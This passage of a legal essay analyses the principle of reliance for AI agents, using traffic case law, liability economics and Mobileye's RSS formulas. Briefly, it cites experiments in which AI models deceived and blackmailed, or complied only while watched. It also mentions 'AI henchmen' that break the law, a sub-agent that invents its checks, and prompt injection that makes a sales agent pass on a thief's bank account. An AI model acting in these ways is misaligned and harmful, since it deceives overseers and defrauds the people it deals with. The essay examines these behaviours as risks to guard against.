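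De Snaijer's solution is to apply a principle of mistrust until a competent authority has certified a robot as safe, and a surgeon who uses one still in trials carries more responsibility. After certification, the surgeon may rely on the robot but must still tell patients about the risks and step in if she notices a defect. De Snaijer's example of a suitable certificate is the European CE mark, which an independent body must issue before a Swiss hospital can use a surgical robot. She acknowledges that current law does not treat the mark as a sufficient basis for trust. To support her proposal, she points out that the law already accepts some deaths in properly conducted surgery, and that people watch newcomers to a field more closely than established colleagues.

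This is the standstill argument with a safety check added, and as such it is persuasive. It is a much weaker answer to the argument from responsibility. A certificate can show that a robot usually cuts well, but it cannot make the robot answerable, so the responsibility gap that de Snaijer gives as the reason for excluding robots would reappear under her own proposal. She notes that the manufacturer or the maintenance staff may be criminally responsible for a malfunction. If they too did everything properly, nobody is criminally responsible, and the patient is in the position that Gless and colleagues reserve for victims of a socially accepted risk.

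Her case also differs greatly from the parts order. In it, a surgeon relies on an automated robot that mostly carries out movements the surgeon has planned, and the surgeon can interrupt it. She sets self-learning robots aside, except that she suggests at the end that surgeons should arguably be able to rely on those too if they carry the mark. The purchasing agent did not choose the supplier's agent, cannot look inside it or switch it off, and is dealing with an owner who may profit from cheating. A surgeon using a bone-cutting laser does not face that last risk. A certificate for a trading agent would have to cover its honesty as well as its accuracy, and whether any certificate can do that is a question about evidence.

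### Duties without personhood

In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) respond to the objection that a machine cannot owe legal duties by proposing that the law treat AI agents as "legal actors". The law attributes actions to a legal actor and imposes duties on it, but a legal actor need not be a legal person, which also has rights. They argue that rights and duties are already separable, since the law protects young children, comatose patients and even rivers while imposing few or no duties on them. An entity that can read the law, reason about it and adjust its behaviour could conversely have duties without rights. The only historical example they find of this is enslaved people, which they mention for completeness and reject as a model.

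Their best illustration is a knife. After a stabbing we blame the person, not the knife, but if a knife could perceive that somebody was about to use it for murder and could retract its blade, it would be reasonable to require it to do so.

Many duties turn on what someone knew or intended, and critics say that software knows and intends nothing. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that courts cannot see into human minds either, so they infer knowledge and intent from outward facts. A court could treat an agent as "knowing" whatever it received as input. The court could also read the agent's written reasoning, though with caution, because that text may not reflect how the agent reached its decision. Or lawmakers could drop the mental element. An agent that never makes false statements to obtain property is complying with the law on deceptive business practices, whatever is going on inside it. *Superintelligence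 and Law* (2026) argues more generally that AI agents that act in the world will either comply with the law or violate it, whatever their legal status. A party deciding whether to rely on an agent mostly needs to know which it will do.

The proposal by O'Keefe and his co-authors would change what a relying party may expect, though they were not writing about the principle of reliance. In the taxi case, the taxi would breach its own duty by running the red light, however careful its provider had been. The driver on green could then say that she relied on the taxi to obey the law, just as she relies on human drivers. But the taxi could not pay damages or serve a sentence, so O'Keefe and his co-authors keep developers and users accountable and would oblige them to ensure that their agents follow the law. Whether the driver has recourse against the provider then depends on how strict that obligation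 is. She would have it if providers answer for every breach by their agents, but not against a careful provider if they answer only for a lack of reasonable care.

The proposal is also narrower than its title suggests. It presents the case as strongest for governments and other high-stakes uses, leaves open when to require law-following agents elsewhere, and does not require an agent to obey every law. It predicts some demand for "AI henchmen", agents that serve their principals loyally and break the law when doing so is advantageous. Even if the proposal became law, a purchasing agent therefore could not presume that an ordinary supplier's agent was designed to follow the law.

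Noam Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) describes an apparent consensus that AI agents are not agents under American common law. It quotes a 2006 statement of the rule that a computer program can be neither principal nor agent.

In an early reply to O'Keefe and colleagues, *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Hernandez Delgado (2025) finds the legal half of the idea more realistic than sceptics might suppose. Spain recognises entities without legal personality, such as investment funds and communities of property owners, which have their own tax numbers and separate assets and can be sued in their own name. Britain's authorised unit trusts are similar. An AI agent could have the same status, with a ring-fenced fund, perhaps an escrowed budget for computing power, from which a court could order fines and damages. The taxi would then have something to pay with. But the analogy is limited, because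 an investment fund's managers make its decisions, and the law governs the fund's conduct through them. The Spanish and British examples show that something that is not a person can have its own assets and be sued, but not that it can obey the law.

Hernandez Delgado herself has doubts on this point. She cites experiments in which AI models behaved well when they could tell they were being tested, and others in which they deceived and blackmailed despite explicit prohibitions. An agent might learn to comply while it is observed and stop when oversight weakens. She also asks whether an agent should follow the letter of the law or its spirit. An agent that follows the letter will look for loopholes, while one that follows the spirit has to make the kind of moral judgement that O'Keefe and colleagues hoped the law would make unnecessary. Both worries matter for reliance because people mostly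 rely on others when they cannot watch them.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) instead attaches every obligation to a legal person. In its proposed architecture, nobody can register an AI agent whose ownership is unclear. An agent that has lost its human principal loses its authority once its credential expires or it fails to report back, and every participating system then refuses to deal with it. This suits the argument from responsibility, because a relying party always has somebody to hold responsible. However, the design does not protect a party whose counterpart operates outside the system. It would also leave room for duties on the agents themselves if the law ever recognised them.

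### Incentives on both sides

Economists defend the principle as a way to minimize the total cost of precautions and accidents, without asking who deserves blame. In *Toward an Economic Theory of Liability* (1973), John Prather Brown modelled accidents as depending on the precautions of two parties, and Steven Shavell later developed the analysis.

Suppose that taking care costs a driver and a pedestrian 3 cents each per crossing. The expected loss from accidents is 2 cents per crossing if both take care, 6 if only one does and 12 if neither does. Under a simple negligence rule, the driver pays for the accident if he was careless, and otherwise the pedestrian bears the loss.

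| Who takes care | Cost of care | Expected accident loss | Total | Driver's share | Pedestrian's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 6 | 2 | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| Only the driver | 3 | 6 | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| Only the pedestrian | 3 | 6 | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| Neither | 0 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 0 |

The total cost is lowest when both sides take care, at 8 compared with 9 or 12 otherwise. If the pedestrian takes care, the driver's cost is 3 with care and 6 without. If the driver takes care, the pedestrian's cost is 5 with care and 6 without. Neither can do better by changing course alone, which economists call an equilibrium. So the pedestrian can expect a careful driver without knowing anything about him, because she knows carelessness would cost him more.

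Now suppose she can see that this driver is careless. Her own care still costs 3, but it now prevents a loss of 6, where with a careful driver it prevented only 4. Society therefore has more reason to want her to take care, but the simple rule gives her less reason to do so, since the driver will pay for everything and she saves 3 by taking no care. Real pedestrians also have other reasons to avoid being hit. The old rule that a careless victim recovered nothing solved this problem, because she would then bear the whole 12 in the bottom row, and spending 3 on care is clearly better. Modern courts get a similar effect by reducing her damages. This is the economic reason for refusing the entitlement to people who are careless themselves, and for ending it once they know that the other side will not behave lawfully.

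So far the model covers only ordinary care, whereas the principle is mainly about extra precautions against other people's breaches. To include these, suppose the pedestrian can also wait until every car has come to a complete stop, at a further cost of 2. With a careful driver, waiting cuts the expected loss from 2 to 1, which is not worth the cost. With a careless driver, it cuts the loss from 6 to 2, which is worth it. If she cannot tell which kind of driver is coming and the chance of a careless one is *q*, waiting saves (1 − *q*) × 1 + *q* × 4, or 1 + 3*q*. That exceeds 2 only when *q* is above one third. The model therefore supports both the entitlement to rely and its exception. The pedestrian can skip the extra step by default, but should take it when she has good reason to think that the driver is careless. The earlier escrow calculation took the chance of defection as given, but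 here the law helps to keep the chance of carelessness low by making carelessness expensive.

The argument therefore carries over to machines only if liability changes how they behave. If a self-driving taxi replaces the driver, liability doesn't deter the taxi itself, but its company pays the damages and can change the software, so the table stays the same. A company may even respond to liability more reliably than a human driver, who can be careless out of tiredness or bad temper without weighing the consequences.

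This can go wrong when the company does not pay in full, because victims cannot trace the agent or the company has no money. If it expects to pay a fraction *f* of the harm, carelessness costs it 6*f* when the pedestrian is careful. When *f* is below one half, that is less than the 3 it would spend on care. Insurance can have the same effect. If the premium does not depend on how careful the company is, the company saves 3 by being careless and its insurer pays for the harm. Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026), a report on a meeting of more than forty scholars in Cambridge, records a disagreement about these incentives. Some participants thought that rules adapted from employers' and corporate liability would give private companies adequate incentives. Others pointed to cybersecurity, where insurers do not seem to have made their customers noticeably more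 secure. Few disputed that liability will deter a government's AI agents less than it deters its human officials.

A company may also pay in full, do its best, and still be unable to make the software behave. Whether the pedestrian waits depends on how often taxis drive carelessly, however hard their makers tried. According to Lawfare, an agent that merely does what its principal intends would by default lack the fear of prison, concern for reputation and personal morality that keep many people within the law even when no one is likely to sue them. Designing agents to follow the law is one way to replace those motives. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has suggested another in a draft proposal that Hernandez Delgado describes. A human counterparty would sign an enforceable contract with trusted human intermediaries to provide a benefit if the agent performs as agreed. The intermediaries would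 make the agent a legally unenforceable promise to pass the benefit on in the form it asks for. This assumes that an agent wants something and believes the promise.

By the same calculation, a machine that relies on others is entitled to skip fewer precautions than a person. Suppose the pedestrian is replaced by a delivery robot whose sensors can make the extra check for half a cent instead of 2 cents. The check now saves at least 1 cent even when every driver is careful, so the robot should always make it, though a human with slower eyes may reasonably skip it. Courts have not decided whether a machine's better senses raise the care they will require of its owner. The case that using a machine should not lower that standard is stronger. O'Keefe and colleagues cite Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, who think that someone who replaces a human agent with software should generally owe as much care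 as before.

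## When the entitlement lapses

The law sometimes withdraws the entitlement to rely altogether, however well a person or machine can see. The exceptions concern warning signs, people who cannot be expected to comply, frequent violations and unclear situations, the relying party's own violation, and supervision. What they would require of an AI agent can only be inferred by analogy.

### Warning signs and the duty to look

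In German law, the entitlement belongs to road users who obey the rules themselves, and it lasts only as long as the visible traffic situation gives no reason to doubt the other person. The Federal Court of Justice (BGH) applied this test on 4 April 2023 in *Schadensersatz nach unfallbedingter Kollision eines Fahrzeugs mit Fußgänger*. At about eleven one night in June 2014, a man started walking across the roadway on a bridge. The roadway was some 12.5 metres wide, with a line down the middle. He came from the left of an approaching driver, whose car hit him after he had crossed the line into its lane. He accepted half the blame and sued for half of his loss.

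Berlin's higher regional court, the Kammergericht, rejected his claim. In its view, a driver need not expect a pedestrian to continue past the centre line when a car is already close. The driver therefore had no duty to react until the man crossed that line, and by then neither braking nor swerving could have prevented the collision.

The BGH held that this stretched the principle too far. Drivers must watch the whole width of the road. They need not expect an adult to step out right in front of them, or a pedestrian who has stopped in the middle to set off again without warning. But this man was running and had not stopped, and the lower court had not found that he ever looked towards the car. The driver should have allowed for him to run straight on.

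The driver and his insurer had insisted that the man was running, because that helped to show that the crash was unavoidable. The man said he had walked. An expert put his speed at 12 to 18 km/h, but the BGH treated the running as the warning sign. At that speed he needed about 1.3 to 1.9 seconds to get from the kerb to the centre line, and a car doing 50 km/h covers roughly 17 to 26 metres in that time. The two courts disagreed about whether the driver had to react within that distance.

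The judgment is narrow. The Kammergericht had left open whether an oncoming van hid the man, so the BGH had to assume that an attentive driver could have seen him from his first step. It sent the case back for a new hearing without finding the driver liable. It also did not decide whether a stricter formula from 1975 always applies. Under that formula, a driver may count on a pedestrian to wait in the middle only if the driver can be sure that the pedestrian has seen him.

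A warning sign has to appear in time for the relying party to act on it, but it need not make a violation certain, since some people who run to the centre line do stop there. A case report from DGUV, the umbrella body of Germany's statutory accident insurers, gives children playing at the roadside and obviously inattentive road users as examples of such signs.

In *Koenig v. Coe*, the California Court of Appeal collected several earlier decisions on how carefully a person must watch for signs that others are breaking the law. *Beseau v. George* allows a driver to expect an approaching car to obey the law but does not permit him "to be indifferent to the movements of such other vehicle". He has to use ordinary care to see whether the other driver is breaking the law. In another case, a Buick on the wrong side of the road hit a bus head-on. The trial judge told the jury that the bus driver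 could assume others would drive lawfully if he was taking the required care himself. The appeal court thought this inadequate because, as judges had explained in a still earlier case, jurors will take such a condition to cover only what a driver does before he makes the assumption. They also need to be told when he must give it up.

Under *Lee v. Stephens*, a driver who sees a car some distance from the junction, with no sign that it is breaking the law, may presume that it will comply and turn his attention to other traffic. Clarence Coe also looked away, but he had already seen a sign that a Buick might not stop, because it was approaching its stop sign at 50 miles an hour without slowing.

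In *Schmitt v. Henderson* (1969), Justice Mosk, writing for a unanimous Supreme Court of California, set an outer limit on the lookout a pedestrian must keep. Schmitt stepped into a crosswalk on a green light and looked only ahead. A car came from behind him, turned left across his path and knocked him down. The jury found for the driver, but the court reversed. Mosk reasoned that a pedestrian who turns to look behind him in effect blinds himself to much more common dangers, such as cars trying to beat the amber light.

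That reasoning would not help a purchasing agent much, because it can read the bank details without missing the delivery terms. If a court applied these cases to agents, the agent would have to read everything the supplier's agent sends about the order and compare it with what the company already knows. It would have to keep doing this until the payment goes out, because a check made when the company first approved the supplier covers only the time before the assumption. It would not have to search the internet for rumours, since the standard is still ordinary care. Its engineers would also need a new list of warning signs, because many familiar ones come from dealing with people. An invoice sent at three in the morning may be odd for a sales clerk, but it is normal for software.

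### Counterparts who cannot be expected to comply

The entitlement can lapse because of who the other person is, even without any sign that they will break the rules. Section 3(2a) of the German traffic code, the Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Straßenverkehrs-Ordnung (StVO)* (2013), requires drivers to rule out any danger to children, people in need of help and older people, especially by slowing down and being ready to brake. Austria's code, as JUSLINE reproduces it, excludes children from the reliance principle, as well as people with impaired sight who carry a white stick or wear a yellow armband, and people with an obvious physical disability. It also excludes anyone whose conspicuous behaviour shows that they cannot understand the dangers of traffic or act on that understanding. Californian jurors hear a similar rule from the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 412. Duty of Care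 Owed Children* (2025), under which adults must anticipate children's ordinary behaviour and be more careful with them than with other adults.

Austria's Supreme Court held in the rulings grouped in OGH (1962) that a driver may rely on a child only if the driver could reliably recognise that the child would behave correctly. One way to tell is to make contact with the child. This is practically impossible with a crowd of schoolchildren, so in 1977 the court expected drivers to slow down considerably, to walking pace if necessary. According to OGH (1968), a nine-year-old still falls under the exception.

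A driver cannot slow down everywhere in case a child appears, though. In May 1974, OGH (1974) held that a driver does not generally have to expect a child to leap out of a hedge or a gateway, but the court later contrasted that case with one in which the driver knew that several children were in a farmyard beside the road. A month after the hedge ruling, OGH (1974) limited the exception to places where the circumstances suggest that children may be on the road. In 1994 the court added that the exception applies only if the driver can perceive the child or something specific, such as a nearby school, points to children. In 2021 it said that drivers must always expect children below school age who are on the roadway to break the rules.

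A traffic sign can be the specific indication. DGUV's *Erhöhte Sorgfaltspflicht des PKW-Fahrers gegenüber Kindern bei Gefahrenzeichen* reports a 1993 judgment in which the BGH held that a driver who passes the sign warning of children must allow for a child running out, in principle at any hour. In California, under *Kading v. Willis*, a driver who should know that children are nearby must take care to discover them and anticipate their "thoughtlessness and impulsiveness".

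Old age is a harder case because most older people cross roads safely. Under the BGH's leading judgment of 19 April 1994, quoted by the reinsurer Gen Re, drivers owe special care to a recognisably older person in any situation where experience suggests that age may prevent that person from coping, even without a concrete sign of unsteadiness. The case concerned a road 7.5 metres wide with a 70 km/h limit. In the bridge case, however, the Kammergericht thought that specific circumstances had to point to a violation even with children and older people. The BGH overturned the decision without discussing that remark.

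Age alone does not end the entitlement. IWW's *Alleinhaftung eines 80-jährigen Pedelec-Fahrers für Unfall nach verkehrswidriger Schrägfahrt* describes a case in which an 80-year-old man was riding an electric bicycle on a separate, sufficiently wide cycle path, then rode diagonally across the road. The approaching motorist did not have to expect this merely because the man was old. The German rule for older people therefore depends on both the person's age and the situation.

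Some AI agents are easy to manipulate. Attackers hide instructions in an email or a web page, and an agent that reads them may follow them as if they came from its owner. Lawyers could compare such an agent to a child. If it were a person, it would fit rather well into the last Austrian category, people who cannot understand a danger or act on that understanding.

But the comparison is weak in two ways. The traffic rules protect the child from the driver, whereas a company that deals with a gullible sales agent is protecting itself, or perhaps its customers, from the agent's mistakes. Also, a six-year-old can't help being young, but the deployer chose to let a gullible agent send out bank details and could replace it tomorrow. If everyone who deals with the agent must take extra care, the deployer saves money by making work for them.

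The German rule for older people is a better model. A sales agent may be dependable about prices and delivery dates and still pass on a forged bank account. A purchasing agent could keep relying on it in ordinary matters, but not where manipulation is both likely and profitable, as with a change of payee or delivery address. The weakness would also have to be recognisable, for example from a published flaw in the product that the supplier uses. A general belief that AI agents are easy to manipulate would not be enough, because it would end the entitlement to rely on any of them.

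Recognising a weakness also helps only if the response is quick enough. OGH (1962) concerned a tram approaching an old pedestrian who was visibly breaking the rules. The court required the driver to brake at once if ringing the bell first might leave too little distance to stop. A purchasing agent makes the same mistake as a driver who rings first if it sends a query about a suspicious account but lets its payment go through in the meantime.

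### Frequent violations and unclear situations

German drivers must drive slowly enough to stop within the distance they can see. In 1976 the higher regional court in Frankfurt considered the case of a slow lorry joining a motorway just after a bend. Drivers on the motorway could have stopped for the lorry if they had all kept to this rule, but the court still required the lorry driver to go to the end of the slip lane and wait for a proper gap. As Kirschbaum points out, this in effect forbade the lorry driver to rely on other drivers obeying the rule, although the judges never mentioned the principle of reliance.

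German lawyers call such breaches "typical violations", and a person may not rely on others to avoid them. It is much less clear how common a violation has to be to count as typical. The commentator Jagusch criticised the courts' handling of the question, and Kirschbaum had to sort the typical violations case by case. One way to limit the exception would be to keep a core of rules that everyone may rely on, however often people break them. Kirschbaum discusses the 50 km/h limit and right of way in this context. A driver waiting in a side road could then assume that approaching cars are doing 50 km/h, even if three in ten do 70.

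A situation can also be unclear when nobody is breaking any rule. The German code, published by the Bundesministerium der Justiz, forbids overtaking in unclear situations. Priority can be unclear too, as when a driver is waiting in a side road and a driver on the main road slows almost to a stop. He may be letting her in, or he may be looking for a house number. Under the code, she may rely on his giving way only if the two of them have reached an understanding, for example with a nod or a wave. A driver who must yield has to make it clear in good time that he will wait, particularly by approaching at a moderate speed, which leaves others with less to assume.

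The exception may apply to a purchasing agent in a trade where 3% of suppliers cheat, but it is unclear whether 3% is enough. That rate is far below the share of drivers who speed on many roads, though cheating could cost much more in a trade with expensive parts. An agent built to presume compliance and watch only for individual signs of cheating would have to learn which violations are typical in each trade.

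Unclear situations will probably be more common. Suppose the bank's system stops responding while the agent is sending a payment, and the agent cannot tell whether the money has gone. The agent should not send it again on the assumption that the supplier would return a double payment. It should ask, and wait for an answer, before it does anything it cannot undo. The agent also should not treat silence as agreement. If the contract allows the supplier to substitute a cheaper grade of steel, the agent may not assume that the supplier won't, and has to get its agreement not to.

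### The relying party's own violation

German courts often say that only people who obey the rules themselves may invoke the principle, and the BGH's test in the bridge case includes that condition. Lawyers disagree about what it means. Some see the right to rely on others as a reward for obeying the rules, which an offender forfeits. Kirschbaum discusses this view under the phrase "premium for one's own good conduct". Others think an offender loses the right only if the offence contributed to the harm. Kirschbaum found the decisions unclear on this point.

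Ingeborg Puppe, who wrote the University of Bonn text on the principle, tests the reward view against a Bavarian case. A woman drove through a village at 85 km/h or more where the limit was 50. Past the sign marking the end of the village, an elderly man was about to cross the road. She was still accelerating when he stepped out without looking toward her, and she could not avoid killing him. The Bavarian Supreme Court upheld her conviction. It rejected the argument that she would not yet have reached the spot if she had kept to the limit, but held that she could not rely on the man to look, because only a driver who drives lawfully may rely on that. It added that he might have misjudged her excessive speed.

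Puppe answers that a man who never looked at the car cannot have misjudged its speed, and the court itself had noted that he did not look. She also objects that the court took away the driver's entitlement because of an offence that was already over, since the driver's speed was legal again once she passed the sign.

Puppe does accept the maxim within limits. Nobody may neglect a duty in the hope that other people's care will prevent the harm. A driver who fails to give way cannot plead that he trusted the driver with priority to brake, even though she must brake if she sees him coming. The principle only helps to determine how much care a person owes, so it no longer applies once it is settled that he took too little. In Puppe's view, this has nothing to do with hypocrisy, and nobody forfeits the right to rely on others in future.

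The reward view has some practical appeal because a court can apply it without reconstructing the accident, and it gives people one more reason to obey the law. But its results can be absurd. Suppose a driver whose licence expired last week crosses on green and is hit by a car running the red light. On the reward view, he should have expected the other car, even though a valid licence would not have prevented the crash. If he was instead driving 10 km/h too fast, the court should ask whether he could have stopped in time at the legal speed. If so, his speeding contributed to the crash and he cannot rely on the other driver's duty to stop. Otherwise, he should keep the entitlement. California's condition that the relying party use ordinary care himself supports this approach.

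The choice matters more for a company than for a driver, because a large company is nearly always breaking some rule. It may have filed a report late or kept some customer data for too long. On the reward view, its purchasing agent could lose the entitlement on every order placed that day because of one late report. If only contributing violations count, the late report doesn't remove the entitlement, because it has no effect on whether the brackets are sound. But if the law required the company to verify the supplier's identity and its agent skipped the check, the company cannot defend itself by saying it trusted the supplier to be genuine.

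Puppe's example of the driver who fails to give way also applies to agents that work in sequence. Suppose one agent is responsible for the load calculation and passes on an unverified figure because the next agent is supposed to check it. The first agent has breached its own duty in the hope that the next agent will correct any error. If the second agent assumes that the first one verified the figure, no one has checked it.

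### Equals and subordinates

Whether the second agent may assume this depends on the relationship between the two agents. Lawyers distinguish teamwork between equals from delegation to a subordinate. A surgeon and an anaesthetist work as equals, so each may rely on the other but must step in if she notices a mistake. A nurse works under the surgeon's direction, so the surgeon has a duty to select, instruct and monitor the nurse.

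People on a building site are often in a similar position to the surgeon and the anaesthetist. In *Tucker v. Lombardo* (1956), an injured worker sued someone other than his employer. California's supreme court approved a jury instruction, which the Judicial Council of California quotes, under which a defendant who was careful himself could assume that the employer had provided a safe place to work and that the worker would make reasonable use of the protection.

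A supervisor may rely on people too, but she must first earn that entitlement by selecting and instructing them, then keep it by doing some monitoring. Section 130 of Germany's Act on Regulatory Offences penalises business owners on a similar basis. An owner commits an offence if he intentionally or negligently fails to supervise, somebody in the business then breaches one of the owner's duties that carries a criminal penalty or a fine, and proper supervision would have prevented the breach or made it much harder. The owner can delegate supervision, but the required measures expressly include appointing the supervisors, choosing them carefully and monitoring them.

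Whether one agent can choose, instruct and stop another is a better guide to their relationship than their job titles. Two agents may have equal standing in a system's design even though one of them hands out the tasks. The purchasing agent cannot choose, instruct or stop the supplier's agent, so it has no duty to supervise it. It can do all three with the sub-agents it starts itself, such as one that searches for suppliers, one that looks them up in the company register and one that reads the contracts. A sub-agent rented from another firm falls in between, because the purchasing agent can choose and instruct it but may see only its results. The purchasing agent therefore has to put more effort into choosing it and checking what it delivers.

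Selecting a sub-agent requires some evidence that it can do the particular job. Starting a second copy of the same model hardly counts as selection, because the copy probably shares the original's weaknesses, and the same problem arises when a copy is used as the monitor. Instruction can also fail without anybody noticing. If the purchasing agent asks only for the cheapest bracket that fits, without mentioning that it will hold a weight above people's heads, a sub-agent that finds a flimsy one has followed its instructions, and the purchasing agent is responsible for the omission.

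Spot checks are better at detecting habits than single errors. Suppose that a sub-agent reports 200 register checks a day and invents five of them. If the purchasing agent repeats a random tenth of the checks, it has a 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%, chance of catching at least one invention on the first day. After five such days, the chance is 1 − 0.9²⁵, or about 93%. So the purchasing agent will probably discover within a week that the sub-agent invents results, but it will miss most of the individual inventions. If a single false report could injure someone, the purchasing agent should repeat that check every time. If the register takes a second to answer each query and the sub-agent reports 200 finished queries after three seconds, that is a concrete warning sign, which a supervisor, like a driver, may not ignore.

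When the sub-agent passes its work on to further agents, section 130 suggests a workable division of duties. The purchasing agent must make sure that the sub-agent monitors the agents below it and that its own instructions reach them intact, but it does not have to repeat every check at the bottom of the chain. A warning about the weight above people's heads is useless if the sub-agent leaves it out when handing on the search.

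### Other people's crimes

The counterparts discussed so far have mostly been careless, confused or tempted to cheat on their own deals. Puppe asks when a person must expect someone else to use his conduct to commit a crime. An older German doctrine, the *Regressverbot*, would have made this easy to answer, because it ends a person's responsibility as soon as someone else freely and deliberately commits the crime.

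According to the University of Bonn text, the Stuttgart court in the case of the pyromaniac and the pile of renovation waste listed parked cars, guns and explosives among the things that people must secure against misuse. If an owner leaves one of these unsecured and another person uses it for a crime, the owner may be held responsible for the result. If a thing is harmless in normal use but dangerous in the wrong hands, the owner only has to guard against careless handling by inexperienced people.

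The nature of the object is one indication that a crime is likely. Another, named by the criminal lawyer Claus Roxin, is the presence of people ready or inclined to commit one. Puppe's only objection is that the presence of such people cannot be the sole test, because the location can matter too.

She adds that the principle does not help a hotel manager who blocks the stairs. The court found that the landlord of a private house had no duty to keep the stairs clear as an escape route, but a hotel does have that duty. If guests die in a fire, the manager cannot say that he trusted people not to commit arson, because fire regulations exist to protect guests from every fire, whoever starts it. Californian courts reach a similar result. The Judicial Council of California quotes *Bigbee v. Pacific Telephone* (1983), in which the state's supreme court held that if conduct is negligent because of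 what a third person is likely to do, that person's act does not excuse it, even if the act is a crime.

An AI agent's passwords and payment keys are like car keys. People steal them in order to misuse them, so the agent should secure them even if it has noticed no thieves. A list of the bracket sizes that the company uses is more like the landlord's cardboard. A public notice that the company pays invoices under 500 euros without human review is harder to classify, because it helps honest suppliers but forgers can also use it to decide how much to ask for. The Stuttgart court would have asked how likely such misuse was. The company might be entitled to leave the notice up at first, but hardly once it has received two forged invoices for 499 euros.

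### A warning sign from a gullible counterpart

Suppose the purchasing agent meets two exceptions in one order. The supplier's agent has confirmed 500 euros' worth of brackets and asks for payment into an account in another firm's name. Security researchers have also publicly reported that the product the supplier uses as its sales agent has a flaw that makes it obey instructions hidden in incoming emails.

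Escrow for 2 euros would be a reasonable answer if the account name were the only problem, because the main danger would then be a supplier who takes the money and ships nothing. But the flaw makes it plausible that the supplier is honest and a thief planted the account number. In that case the brackets arrive as ordered, and the escrow service releases the 500 euros to the thief's account. The supplier has not been paid and will ask for its money.

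Asking the supplier's agent to confirm the account is no better, because if the thief has deceived the agent, it will confirm the wrong number in good faith.

The purchasing agent should therefore hold the payment and have someone contact a person at the supplier through a channel the thief does not control, such as a telephone number in the company register. If this check takes 5 euros' worth of staff time, it still costs less than the expected loss of about 10 euros from the odd account name alone. The company can still assume that the brackets are sound, because neither the account name nor the flaw in the sales agent is a reason to doubt the steel.

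## How self-driving cars turn reasonable assumptions into formulas

A court can decide after an accident whether a driver should have noticed that a pedestrian was running, but the engineers of a self-driving car have to settle such questions beforehand, in numbers. The best-known attempt to do this is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules and formulas from Mobileye, a company that makes self-driving and driver-assistance systems.

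Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, start from the duty of care in negligence law. They repeat the standstill argument and conclude that drivers must make "reasonable" assumptions about what others will do. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), gives those assumptions numerical values.

A car surrounded by other cars cannot stop them from hitting it. "On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars" therefore promises only that an RSS car will not cause an accident and will make up for reasonable mistakes by others. The promise also had to be provable. The paper estimates that human driving leads to about one death per million hours, and that society will accept machines only if they are a thousand times safer. Showing that by test drives would take some 30 billion miles, and any change to the planning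 software would mean starting again.

### Five rules

RSS formalises five rules of common sense:

1. Stay far enough back to avoid hitting the car in front.
2. Leave other cars enough room when moving into their lane.
3. "Right-of-way is given, not taken."
4. Take care where you cannot see far.
5. If you can prevent an accident without causing another, do so.

The third rule combines the principle of reliance with its main exception. Mobileye explains that drivers normally trust others to respect the right of way, but give up their own when someone else ignores it. In the paper's example, a car has a green light, but another car, whose light is red, is stuck in the junction. The first car has priority but must still brake if it has room to. The jurors in *Bogner* heard much the same about ignoring obvious danger.

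### A safe distance, step by step

The first rule produces the best-known formula. A car following another in a single lane must leave enough room to stop if the car ahead suddenly brakes. Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h). The follower takes 0.5 seconds to respond, during which it might still be accelerating at 3 m/s², and then brakes at 4 m/s² or more. It assumes the car ahead will brake at no more than 8 m/s². These values are illustrative.

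1. During the response time the follower covers 20 × 0.5 + ½ × 3 × 0.5², or about 10.4 metres, and its speed rises to 21.5 m/s.
2. Braking from that speed at 4 m/s² takes another 21.5² / (2 × 4), or about 57.8 metres. The follower therefore needs 68.2 metres to stop.
3. The car ahead also keeps moving while it brakes. At 8 m/s² it covers 20² / (2 × 8), or 25 metres.
4. The follower must leave the difference, which is about 43 metres.

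In general, let *v* be the follower's speed, *u* the speed of the car ahead, *ρ* the response time and *a* the follower's greatest acceleration during it. Let *b* be the least braking the follower will then apply, and *B* the hardest braking it assumes of the car ahead. The minimum gap is

*d* = *vρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v* + *aρ*)² / 2*b* − *u*² / 2*B*,

or zero if this comes out negative. It is enough to compare where the two cars stop because the follower brakes less hard than the car ahead might. Once the two speeds are equal, the gap only shrinks until both cars are standing still, so it is smallest at the end.

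Only the last term depends on what the follower assumes about the other driver. The table varies that assumption and nothing else. The values in the last column apply if every car is five metres long and keeps exactly the minimum gap.

| Hardest braking assumed of the car ahead | Distance it still covers | Gap the follower must keep | Cars per lane per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 33 m | 35 m | about 1,800 |
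| 8 m/s² | 25 m | 43 m | about 1,500 |
| 10 m/s² | 20 m | 48 m | about 1,350 |
| Instant stop | 0 m | 68 m | about 980 |

Assuming that the car ahead brakes at no more than 8 m/s² saves 25 metres of road per car and lets the lane carry about 50% more cars than if everyone had to allow for an instant stop. In legal terms, the follower is entitled to rely on those 25 metres, and leaving a gap of only 43 metres is not careless.

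The formula doesn't match the law exactly, because the law lets a driver assume that others will act lawfully and carefully, whereas the formula lets her assume that they will not brake harder than a set limit. A driver who brakes at 9 m/s² to avoid hitting a child is behaving well, but under RSS she has exceeded the limit and is responsible if the car behind hits hers. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) objects more generally that RSS can misplace responsibility when a car helps other road users by departing from its prescribed response.

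### Why cars that all comply never collide

Under RSS, a situation is dangerous once two cars are closer than the safe distance. The car behind has until the end of its response time to start braking, and must then brake at *b* or more until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. The car ahead must not brake harder than *B*.

The proof that the follower never hits the car ahead works by induction over time. It starts from any moment when the gap is safe. A collision can happen only after the gap becomes unsafe. At the first moment when it does, the gap is exactly the safe distance, which is defined so that the prescribed braking prevents a collision. The follower therefore either gets back to a safe gap or stops without touching the car ahead. If it stops, it must stay put until the gap is safe. In both cases the gap becomes safe again, and the argument repeats from that moment.

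Sideways movement works in a similar way. Two cars are in danger only if they are too close both lengthways and sideways, and whichever distance became unsafe last determines how each car must respond. If one car drifts towards another that is holding its lane, the drifting car must stop drifting, and the other does not have to brake at first.

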